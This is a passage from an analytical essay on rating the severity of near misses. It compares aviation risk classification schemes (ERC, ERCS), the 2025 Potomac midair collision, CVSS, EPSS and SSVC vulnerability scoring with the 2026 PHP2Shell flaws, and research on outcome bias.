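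The ARMS group avoided these problems by assessing only the risk that the event would escalate into an accident during the flight in which it occurred. It left the chance of recurrence to a later assessment of a defined problem, such as windshear on the approach to a particular airport.

The resulting method, Event Risk Classification (ERC), has two steps. In the first, the rater imagines that the event had escalated into an accident, with the same airport, aircraft, crew and weather. If an accident was virtually impossible, the event gets the lowest score. Otherwise the rater considers all the credible accidents, including improbable ones, and picks what Nisula calls the "most probable" outcome. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), a review of the method, calls it the "most credible" outcome and distinguishes it from the worst.

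The rater then judges the barriers that remained between the event and that accident. Barriers that had already failed don't count. The barrier that worked does, along with any behind it. There are four grades:

- **Effective:** several good barriers remained, as when a passenger smokes in the toilet and the feared accident is a fire in flight.
- **Limited:** the situation was abnormal but the margin was still considerable, as when a moderate loading error makes the aircraft slightly harder to lift off.
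- **Minimal:** something remained, but not much, such as an alarm just before the aircraft would have hit the ground.
- **Not effective:** only luck, or exceptional skill that nobody trains for or requires, prevented the accident.

The two answers give a score.

| Most credible accident | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (loss of the aircraft, or three or more deaths) | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
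| Major (one or two deaths, several serious injuries or major damage) | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The group based the gaps between the rows on insurance data, in which losses from the three classes of accident had a ratio of roughly 1:5:25. Nisula calls the derivation "semi-scientific". Values such as 101 and 102 give each cell its own number, so an analyst can tell from the score which cell the rater chose.

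Nisula grades the near-overrun at 500 because the most probable accident was a slow overrun with injuries but without multiple deaths, and only luck or favourable conditions had stopped the aircraft on the runway. A score of 500 is in the red zone, which means the airline should investigate immediately. A rater who imagined the worst case would have given 2,500, and one who thought the damaged brakes still offered a minimal barrier would have given 101.

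Luck does not lower an event's ERC score, whereas INES can count it as protection. ERC also gives no extra weight to actual harm. *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, an ICAO training presentation (Chakib, 2021), puts accidents that happened in the same "not effective" column as those that only luck or exceptional skill prevented. If the aircraft had rolled slowly off the runway and several people had been injured, the event would still have scored 500.

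The two steps can conflict. Suppose the aircraft stopped in time only because the runway was dry. In the first step, the rater has to keep the weather as it was, but in the second, the dry runway counts as luck and earns no credit. The rater has to decide which facts are fixed and which were lucky, and the guidance can't settle that for every event.

Because the scores leave out frequency, an airline can add them up without counting frequency twice. In Nisula's chart of unstable approaches at five airports, one airport has the most events and another has the highest rate per landing, but a third has the highest total score, perhaps because the ground around it is so dangerous that an overrun would kill nearly everyone.

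ICAO's review recommends the method as simple and practical, with some reservations. An organisation must first work out which barriers matter in its own operations. The method also treats an accident as a sequence of failures, which doesn't suit accidents that arise from interactions across a system. Nobody has revised the method since 2010, because the working group no longer meets.

### The European scheme

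The European Union has written a similar method into law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) requires the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS) to address the risk of an occurrence "and not its actual outcome". National aviation authorities have had to use the scheme since January 2023. The rules are in the regulation's annex, *The common European risk classification scheme*, from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

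The rater first chooses the most likely of ten accident types: a collision in the air, loss of control, a collision on the runway, a runway excursion (in which the aircraft leaves the runway), fire or loss of cabin pressure, damage on the ground, hitting an obstacle in flight, flying into terrain, other injuries, and a security breach. The number of people who might die then determines a letter.

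| Possible deaths | Typical case | Letter | Value if the accident happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | A large airliner, or any aircraft over a heavily populated area | X | 1,000,000 |
| 20 to 100 | A medium airliner | S | 500,000 |
| 2 to 19 | A small certified aircraft | M | 100,000 |
| 1 | An uncertified aircraft | I | 10,000 |
| 0 | Injuries only | E | 1,000 |

The letter depends mostly on the size of the aircraft and what was underneath it. A near-collision between two light aircraft, for example, would get an M over farmland and an X over a city. Some types of accident have a lower maximum. A runway excursion can't get more than an S, however large the aircraft.

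To work out how close the accident came, the rater goes through eight barriers in order.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Design and maintenance of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| 2. Planning before the flight | 2 |
| 3. Regulations and procedures | 3 |
| 4. People noticing the danger and acting on it | 2 |
| 5. Warning systems, and people's response to them | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 |
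| 7. Protections that limit the outcome, including "providence" | 1 |
| 8. Low energy (only for excursions, ground damage and injuries) | 1 |

The rater identifies the barrier that stopped the event and adds its weight to the weights of any later barriers that remained. The rater ignores earlier barriers because the event had already got past them. The rater then halves the total and rounds up to get a number from 0 to 9, where 0 means the worst likely accident happened. Each step away from 0 divides the value in the first table by ten, so a near miss graded X1 scores 100,000 and one graded X2 scores 10,000.

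In this arithmetic, every two points of barrier weight correspond to a tenfold reduction in the chance of an accident. Ignoring the rounding, three points for a warning system imply about a 30-fold reduction, and five points for design imply about a 300-fold one. The regulation doesn't give the source of the weights.

### Grading the near-overrun

An aircraft with 110 passengers belongs in the top category for possible deaths, but the near-overrun is classed as an excursion, and excursions are rated no higher than S. The maintenance barrier failed, and the number depends on what stopped the aircraft. The last two rows of this table add details that are not in Nisula's example, and all three rows assume that every later barrier remained.

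| What stopped the aircraft | Weights | Grade | Colour | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 1 + 1 = 2 | S1 | Red | 50,000 |
| The pilots' last-moment recovery | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | S2 | Red | 5,000 |
| The pilots' response to an overrun warning | 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 | S3 | Yellow | 500 |

The first row matches Nisula's account, so S1 is the natural grade. S1 is high-risk, as was the event's grade under ERC. However, ERC scores a lucky escape the same as the accident, while ERCS scores it at a tenth of the accident's value.

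An actual overrun could also be graded S1. If the aircraft had left the runway at walking pace and everyone had climbed out unhurt, the low energy of the event would have prevented the deaths that the S represents. A rater would probably count only that barrier, with a weight of 1, and give the same grade as for the aircraft that stopped on the tarmac. This would surprise a passenger, but it is consistent with the law, under which raters must disregard the outcome.

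The rater also imagines a different accident under each scheme, the most credible one for ERC and the "worst likely" one for ERCS. In practice, an ERCS rater picks the most likely type of accident but then assumes a death toll based largely on how many people could have been aboard. Nisula judged that the overrun would have been slow and probably wouldn't have killed several people. An ERCS rater can't use that judgement when choosing the letter, although the cap on excursions and the low-energy barrier roughly allow for it. For the crane in the earlier example, the rater would assume one death under ERC but would include the queue of ten under ERCS, because that many deaths were possible.

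I think ERC's question is better for an airline deciding what to do about one event, because it uses what the staff know about it. ERCS is better for comparing reports from many countries, because two raters can look up an aircraft's size more reliably than they can guess the speed of an overrun that didn't happen.

Airlines can still send in ERC scores. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) requires authorities to convert them to ERCS by a set procedure when the report contains enough information. The conversion keeps the airline's judgement about the barriers but replaces its view of how bad the accident would have been with a severity based on the type of occurrence and the aircraft's weight.

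### Whether assessors agree

ICAO's review says that ERC is far less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix, and Chakib calls ERCS "less bias-prone" than ERC. Neither reports a test in which several assessors graded the same events.

Both claims are plausible. With ERC, raters no longer have to guess how often an event will recur, and ERCS replaces much of the judgement about severity with fixed categories. But raters must still decide which barrier stopped the event, and in the near-overrun that decision alone changes the value by a factor of 100. In the hospital study by Kunac and colleagues, reviewers agreed much less about potential injuries than about actual ones, and I see no obvious reason why aviation assessors wouldn't have the same difficulty.

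EASA could easily test whether national authorities grade consistently by sending the same 100 reports to several of them and comparing the grades. EU countries had to submit their first reports on the use of the scheme by 31 March 2026, and EASA is responsible for reviewing them.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings a year later in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Its chair, Homendy, gave Congress the full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

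The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river that passed under the approach to one of the runways. Helicopters were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. Even at 200 feet along the eastern shore, a helicopter would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airliners apart. Controllers relied mainly on helicopter crews to see the airliners and avoid them.

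Several barriers failed that night. The helicopter crew twice told the controller that they had the jet in sight, but the NTSB concluded that they didn't know a collision was coming. The controller told them to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of the instruction. The jet's collision-avoidance system warned its pilots of nearby traffic about 20 seconds before impact. It gave no commands to climb or descend because its designers had suppressed them below 900 feet to prevent false alarms.

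Analysts later searched radar data for earlier encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport. The data cover 944,179 commercial flights arriving or departing between October 2021 and December 2024.

| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Events | Share of flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 1 in 62 |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 1 in 4,500 |
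| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 1 in 11,000 |

The total of 15,214 includes the two smaller groups and is the least informative of the three figures, though it received most of the attention after the accident. A nautical mile is about 6,000 feet, and the radar data don't show whether a pilot was watching the other aircraft and keeping clear of it, as the rules allowed. Many of these encounters were probably routine. The 85 closest, about two a month, are harder to dismiss.

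Pilots and controllers had also reported close calls. Airline pilots filed 85 such reports between February 2020 and October 2024, and some reports in other systems described the same runway. The Army's near-miss system contained no reports from the area.

### Rating, aggregation or action?

The FAA's reviewers missed the danger of a midair collision in the Washington area. An automated system called ARIA scores encounters by how close the aircraft are, how close they are likely to get and how fast they are converging, then sends the riskiest to FAA staff for review. ARIA produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The FAA defines a near midair collision as any incident in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and could have collided, or in which a pilot reports a collision hazard.

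According to Homendy, the reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken the rules. This is a poor test of how close an accident came, because an encounter can be legal and still dangerous. An FAA safety manager also acknowledged that reviewers could differ in their "perception of what is the possibility of collision".

A barrier method might not have done much better. Suppose a rater had used ERCS for the 85 closest encounters, and all of them had involved medium airliners, for which an actual collision scores 500,000.

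| Barriers the rater counts | Grade | Total for 85 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Luck only | S1 | 4,250,000 |
| The helicopter crew saw the airliner, with late recovery and luck in reserve | S2 | 425,000 |
| The same, with warning systems also in reserve | S4 | 4,250 |

The encounters add up to almost one collision on the middle assumption and less than a hundredth of a collision on the most generous one. The generous grade would often have been wrong, since the commands to climb or descend don't work at low altitude. Even the middle grade depends on crews having seen the aircraft they said they saw. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered a controller's warning before he had found the traffic, if he knew it was far away. In those cases, a rater reading the radio transcript would have counted visual contact as a barrier before the pilot had seen the other aircraft.

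The FAA held the radar data but didn't routinely combine it to look for dangerous places. The airline had no access to it, and the Army took no part in the industry's data-sharing programme. Helicopter operators often didn't know they had triggered alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

It is easy to overstate how clearly the combined data would have pointed to the accident. A map of close encounters showed clusters in several places around the airport, of which the accident site was one. Collision-avoidance commands were less common at the airport than nationally, at 13.9 per 10,000 flights against 21.7, which put it 114th out of 257 airports. Anyone ranking airports by that measure would have looked elsewhere first. (The measure was also blind to the danger on Route 4, because the system doesn't issue those commands to an aircraft descending through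 the last 900 feet.)

Controllers at the airport had found the problem without these statistics. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, and it repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled hearing little from senior managers about why nothing happened. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, saying that hotspots were for traffic on the ground. FAA rules required an annual review of helicopter routes, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had carried one out.

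AeroXplorer's *100% Preventable* quotes the NTSB's statement of probable cause, which covers the placement of the route, the failure to review routes and available data, and the failure to act on recommendations. I think the last of these matters most for judging severity scales. The people who knew the airspace best had correctly identified the accident and its location more than a decade in advance, so the FAA would have learned little more from a higher severity score. The FAA removed the section of Route 4 on 14 March 2025, six weeks after the collision, so the change was evidently not hard to make.

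Better ratings could still have helped the controllers make their case, because a proposal backed by 85 very close encounters is harder to ignore than one backed by a single near-collision in 2013. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly tell everyone involved when one occurs. It also wants an independent panel to examine the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic organisation, where some staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising concerns.

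## Software vulnerabilities: severity before anything has happened

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a computer has the same base score when a researcher finds it as when a criminal uses it to empty a bank account.

The *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* from FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, defines a base score that stays constant over time and assumes the "reasonable worst case impact" across the different places people use the software. Hospital staff rating a close call under the VA's scheme imagine much the same thing, but for a particular patient, while a CVSS rater has to consider every computer that might run the program.

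### How the base score works

Version 3.1 combines two sets of metrics. Exploitability measures how easy an attack would be:

- **Attack vector:** whether the attacker can strike over the internet or needs to be closer, down to touching the machine.
- **Attack complexity:** whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control.
- **Privileges required:** whether the attacker needs an account on the system first.
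- **User interaction:** whether somebody else has to do something, such as open a file.

Impact measures what a successful attacker could do to the confidentiality of data, its integrity (whether anyone has tampered with it) and the availability of the system. The rater grades each as none, low or high.

Every answer has a number, and NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US standards institute, combines them. Take a flaw that anyone can attack over a network, without obstacles, and that gives them full control. "High" impact counts as 0.56, so:

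Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The total is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8 out of 10. If the attacker needs local access to the computer, the first 0.85 becomes 0.55. Exploitability falls to 2.52 and the score to 8.4. (A slightly different formula applies if the attack can spread damage beyond the flawed component.)

| Invented flaw | Exploitability | Impact | Base score |
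|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack, no obstacles, full control | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 |
| The same, but needing local access | 2.52 | 5.87 | 8.4 |
| Full control, but with every metric at its most difficult | 0.12 | 5.87 | 6.0 |
| Network attack, no obstacles, slight disruption to the service | 3.89 | 1.41 | 5.3 |

The third attacker needs physical access to the machine and administrator privileges, and must also wait for particular conditions and get help from a user. These requirements make the exploitability figure 32 times lower than the first flaw's, but the score falls only from 9.8 to 6.0 because the formula adds exploitability to impact. An estimate of expected harm would instead multiply the chance of an attack by the damage, as in the crane example. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

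The numbers in the formula come from expert opinion. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* compared the formula's scores with those of the closest scoring systems that fit the experts' recorded judgements perfectly, and found an average difference of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.40. The formula therefore represents the experts' views well, but this comparison doesn't test whether those views match what attackers do.

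Raters also apply the metrics inconsistently. In a 2024 study by Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 59 CVSS users re-rated flaws they had rated some months earlier, and 68% of the users gave different severity ratings.

### Version 4.0 and the missing metrics

FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 in November 2023. Instead of using a single formula, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare typical members of each group, and used the comparisons to set the scores. A calculator looks up a vulnerability's group and adjusts the score slightly within it. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* shows that raters now also grade the impact on the flawed system separately from the impact on connected systems.

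The threat metric adjusts the score according to whether attackers are using the flaw, whether attack code merely exists, or whether neither is known. A flaw that is easy to attack over a network and gives full control of one system scores 9.3 if attacks have happened and 8.9 if only attack code exists. If there is no sign of either, it still gets a high score of 8.1.

The environmental metrics let an organisation adjust the rating to its own computers. A hospital could raise the importance of availability for the system that displays patients' drug charts. It could also record that an attacker can't reach that system from the internet, which would lower the score.

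Vendors and researchers usually publish only the base score, because they can't know how each customer has set up the software. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* version 4.0 specification sets any blank threat and environmental metrics to the values that give the highest severity. A company that uses published scores unchanged therefore treats every flaw as though criminals were already exploiting it.

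FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends filling in the other metrics as well as the base metrics. The security company Rapid7 (2023) observed that only the base metrics were used in practice under earlier versions, partly because the others take time and staff that organisations would rather use elsewhere. Filling them in still takes time and staff under version 4.0. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* also lists supplemental metrics, such as human safety and whether attackers could automate the attack, but these don't affect the score.

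### Few flaws are ever exploited

Attackers exploit few software vulnerabilities. In *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction* (2020), Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues examined about 76,000 vulnerabilities that became public between 2009 and 2018 and found evidence of real attacks on 5.5% of them.

High base scores are a poor guide to which flaws attackers will try to exploit. FIRST found that, of the 139,473 flaws with a version 3 score on 1 October 2023, attackers tried to exploit 3,852, or 2.8%, over the next 30 days. It then compared two rules for deciding what to fix. One was the common practice of fixing every flaw with a base score of 7 or more. The other used the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates the chance of an attack.

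| Rule | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws included | Share of the fixes that were for exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 (82%) | 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 (63%) | 65% |

A company that followed the first rule would fix more than half of all flaws, but only 4% of the flaws it fixed would be ones that were attacked that month. Picking flaws at random would have been nearly as efficient, at 2.8%.

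Still, the base score has some predictive value. Only about 1.2% of the flaws that scored below 7 were exploited, so a high-scoring flaw was more than three times as likely to be exploited as a low-scoring one. These figures count only the attacks that sensors detected, so they may miss targeted uses, such as a spy exploiting a flaw against a single ministry.

A base score measures severity and doesn't forecast attacks, so a low rate of attack doesn't make it wrong. But it is a mistake to fix vulnerabilities in order of base score, because the score, unlike the FAA's hazard ratings, isn't paired with a likelihood.

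### Three ways to bring attacks back in

EPSS supplies the missing probability, which is the chance that somebody will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST publishes a figure for each flaw and updates it daily. The model is trained on past attacks and uses clues such as the type of flaw, the vendor and whether attack code is public. The current version dates from March 2025.

The figure resembles the NRC's conditional probabilities, but it covers attempts anywhere in the world, not the chance that an attack on a given company would succeed. It also doesn't measure how bad the result would be. The 10% rule missed 1,417 flaws that attackers later used, so a hospital that ignored everything below the threshold would be taking a considerable risk.

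Since November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, and federal civilian agencies must fix each one by a deadline. CISA added about 245 vulnerabilities in 2025, when around 48,000 new ones became public.

CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities can include flaws that have caused no harm. CISA counts attempted as well as successful exploitation, even if the target was a decoy, so the equivalent of a near miss in accident reporting is enough for a flaw to be listed.

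A flaw's inclusion in a catalogue of known attacks is good evidence that it needs fixing, but an unlisted flaw may need fixing too. The security company VulnCheck, which keeps a broader list, counted 884 flaws whose exploitation first became known in 2025. Such catalogues also list flaws only after attackers have exploited them, which is too late to protect the first victims.

The third remedy replaces the score with a decision. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute devised Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), and CISA publishes its own version. The user answers questions about whether attacks are under way, whether attackers could automate them, whether an attacker would gain partial or total control, and how much an attack would harm the organisation's work and the public. The table gives CISA's decisions for a flaw that allows automated attacks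 and total control.

| State of exploitation | Low harm | Medium harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known attack code | Track | Track | Attend |
| Attack code is public | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Attacks are under way | Attend | Act | Act |

"Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal round of updates, and "Track*" means doing the same but watching the flaw more closely until then. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than the normal round, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible. Like the INES tables, the tree is coarse, and someone still has to judge what counts as high harm. But two people who disagree can see which answer they disagree about, which is much harder when one has scored a flaw 8.1 and the other 8.9.

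### More reports and less time

All three remedies work best if attackers give some warning. VulnCheck found that about 29% of the flaws on its 2025 list were attacked on or before the day they entered the public register of vulnerabilities, up from 24% in 2024. For those flaws, waiting for evidence of attacks would have meant waiting for somebody's computer to be attacked before a fix was widely known.

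AI has added to the pressure by making flaws easier to find. The security team for PHP, a programming language used to build websites, published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and 21 October 2026, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). It also worked through more than 100 reports in that period that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The PHP Foundation attributes the growth in reports to AI-assisted research.

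AI tools help the PHP security team sort vulnerability reports, but a member still reads each one and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict, Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*. A severity score can't help with this check, because anyone can write "critical" on a report of a flaw that doesn't exist.

Faster discovery also makes predictions based on past data less reliable. EPSS was trained on data from years when developing an attack took skilled people a lot of time. If AI reduces the skill and time required, attackers may start using kinds of flaw they used to ignore, and the model's predictions would take a while to reflect the change. This is a reason to retrain EPSS often rather than return to base scores, which would rank those flaws exactly as before.

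### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs about 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

In 2024, a PHP developer saw the first signs of one of the problems while fixing a different one found by an outside audit. Colleagues suspected that an attacker might be able to use it, but nobody could find a way, and other problems had a clearer impact. The team designed several possible fixes, each with drawbacks, and couldn't agree on one. The PHP Foundation says the lack of a known attack contributed to the delay, which it calls a structural failure.

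On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif and a team at OpenAI separately reported attacks that relied on the same underlying flaw. Fixing it became the top priority that day. The flaw had been just as dangerous in 2024, but a rating of potential consequences could not reflect the danger until someone had worked out what the flaw could lead to. In this case, researchers using AI worked it out.

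The maintainers planned to publish the fix on 22 October, but word leaked two days early. They moved the release forward and, before giving any details, announced that both flaws scored 9.2 under version 4.0 (Redmond 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). The leaked report had given a score of 10.0, according to *php2shell* (Deniz 2026), a developer's account of securing more than 300 websites in a day.

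Security agencies told organisations to install the fix or take their systems offline (Kelly, 2026, *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*). Banks in Japan went offline (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

A score of 9.2 could not show whether closing a site was worthwhile. Suppose a day offline would cost a shop £20,000 and a break-in would cost it £1 million. Closing pays only if the chance of a break-in that day is above 2%. A charity whose website lists only its opening hours would need a far higher chance to justify closing. Both had the same base score, and on the first day nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance of a break-in.

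The feared wave of break-ins did not happen. By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) cites many experts who said that most of the public attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

On the afternoon of 26 October, there were still no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers whose setup favoured the attacker. Two security companies had withdrawn or played down earlier warnings. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses sending malicious requests in the first five days and also found no mass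 exploitation.

CISA added both flaws to its catalogue that day. The base score had not changed, but for a hospital whose patients depended on its website, CISA's SSVC decision tree would have given "Attend" on 21 October, when attack code was already public, and "Act" once attacks were under way.

The good news of 26 October was already out of date. Three days later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) described findings by the security company Dream that suspected Chinese attackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. Two of the firewalls appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Unlike a flattened house, which surveyors can photograph the next morning, a break-in may stay hidden for days or years, so even a rating of actual consequences would have been provisional.

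### Was 9.2 too high?

The 9.2 score describes the weakness itself fairly well. Attackers ran code on servers without logging in, first on decoys and then on real equipment. The security firm Trail of Bits also developed an attack that its chief executive says works on ordinary production servers, but the firm has not released it.

The score was much less useful for judging how hard the attack would be. Under version 4.0, a flaw that gives an outsider full control of one system scores 9.3 if the attack requires no special conditions and 9.2 if it does. Only a tenth of a point separates an attack that an unskilled person can copy from one that must be tailored to each target, though that difference probably mattered more than anything else in the first week.

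Anyone who took the 9.2 rating as a forecast of mass break-ins was wrong about the first few weeks, possibly because of the warning itself. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in 1936 that a public prediction can fail because people hear it and change what they do. In this case, people installed fixes, blocked suspicious requests and closed websites. The small number of break-ins could mean that the flaws were overrated or that the warning worked.

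Decoy servers help to separate these explanations, because their owners leave them unprotected on purpose. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) logged about 209,000 attempts against the company's sensors between 21 and 28 October. Only two succeeded, both on the last day and from the same address. Patching can't explain why attackers failed to break into vulnerable decoys for a week. (Two in 209,000 isn't a success rate, though, since many of the attempts may have hit sensors that were never vulnerable.)

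Technical difficulty probably explains most of the calm in the first week, but it only delays attackers who keep working on the problem. Deniz mentions a contest with a prize of $2,000 in Bitcoin, stored on an unpatched server. A researcher claimed it after about 19 hours, then published the method. The warning probably helped mainly by reducing the number of unpatched servers before better attacks became available. Figures on how quickly owners installed the fix, and on later break-ins at those who didn't, would show how much it helped.

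Other fields avoid this confusion by measuring something that precautions can't change. Evacuation saves lives in a hurricane but doesn't affect the wind, so forecasters can check the category afterwards. The IAEA rates large nuclear accidents by the release of radioactive material for a similar reason. Decoy systems could provide such a measure for software if several organisations ran them in typical configurations and published how many were compromised each day. These counts would show how dangerous a flaw was to people who ignored the warning.

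Without such a measure, people will judge the warning by its outcome. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. By then PHP had fixed seven more critical flaws, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. One of the November patches completed an October fix that had not fully worked. An owner who had decided that the October warning was a false alarm would have had less reason to install the November patches quickly.

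## What the evidence says about near misses

An owner who skips a patch because nothing happened after the last warning is using an outcome to judge the warning. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) measured how strongly outcomes affect such judgements. They asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead with it. On average, the students rated this decision 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died.

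Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, students rated the successes 0.70 points higher. The true effect may be larger, because every student rated both versions and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey also asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they had still rated the successes higher.

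People sometimes call a decision "bad" when they only mean that it turned out badly, so some students may have misunderstood the question. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey used only the ratings of people who said the outcome should not affect how they rated the decision. A smaller gap remained, at 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30.

Their experiment on gambling is closer to a near miss because it includes results that never happened. A man chooses between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. People rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 (again out of 30) if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and at 9.3 if they learned that it would have paid $300, although he received $200 in both cases. Asking raters to consider what might have happened therefore does not eliminate outcome bias, because hypothetical outcomes can bias them too.

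In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, after publishing their hypotheses and methods. Each person saw only one ending. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 when the patient survived and 0.45 when he died, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. These are large effects for psychology, but they come from a single scenario. Nobody rated the decision without knowing how it ended, so the experiment can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

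In the replication, only 44 people said the outcome should not count, whereas almost all the students Baron and Hershey asked in the original study had said so. Those 44 still rated successes higher, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). But most of the other participants thought it was right to consider the outcome, so their ratings were at least consistent with their own principles.

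The severity of an outcome can also influence experts' judgments. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. No reviewer saw both versions of a case, according to Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a report on a meeting about anaesthetic safety.

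Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 cases. A hospital that asks experts to review a mild injury is therefore more likely to be told that nothing needs fixing. Reviewers might be even more lenient when nobody was hurt, but the experiment did not test this because every patient in it had been injured.

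### When an outcome is evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be evidence of how good a decision was. A reviewer rarely knows everything the decision-maker knew, and bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do. Suppose one surgeon in ten is careless, and careless surgeons lose 16% of their patients in a certain operation while the others lose 8%. The chance that the surgeon was careless rises from 10% to 18% if a patient dies, and falls to 9% if the patient survives. A reviewer who knows nothing else should therefore think somewhat worse of the surgeon after a death, but hardly any better after a survival.

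Baron and Hershey ruled out this kind of inference by telling people everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. In the gambling experiment, a fair roulette wheel determined the result. Caplan's reviewers, however, worked from case summaries, which leave things out. An anaesthetist might reasonably suspect that a patient with permanent damage had gone without oxygen for longer than the summary indicated. Some of the 31-point fall may therefore reflect sound reasoning.

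Baron and Hershey also think it can make sense to punish people more heavily for worse results, because it is usually hard to establish what someone knew, and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were.

This defence of judging by outcomes gets weaker as investigators learn more. Someone who has examined the crane's brake and read its maintenance records learns nothing more about the brake from knowing that the pavement was empty. So it is more reasonable to rely on the outcome in a first report, written within hours, than in a rating made after a full investigation.

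### "It held" and "it almost failed"

People also use outcomes to decide what to do next. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers count near misses as successes and feel safer after them, so organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures.

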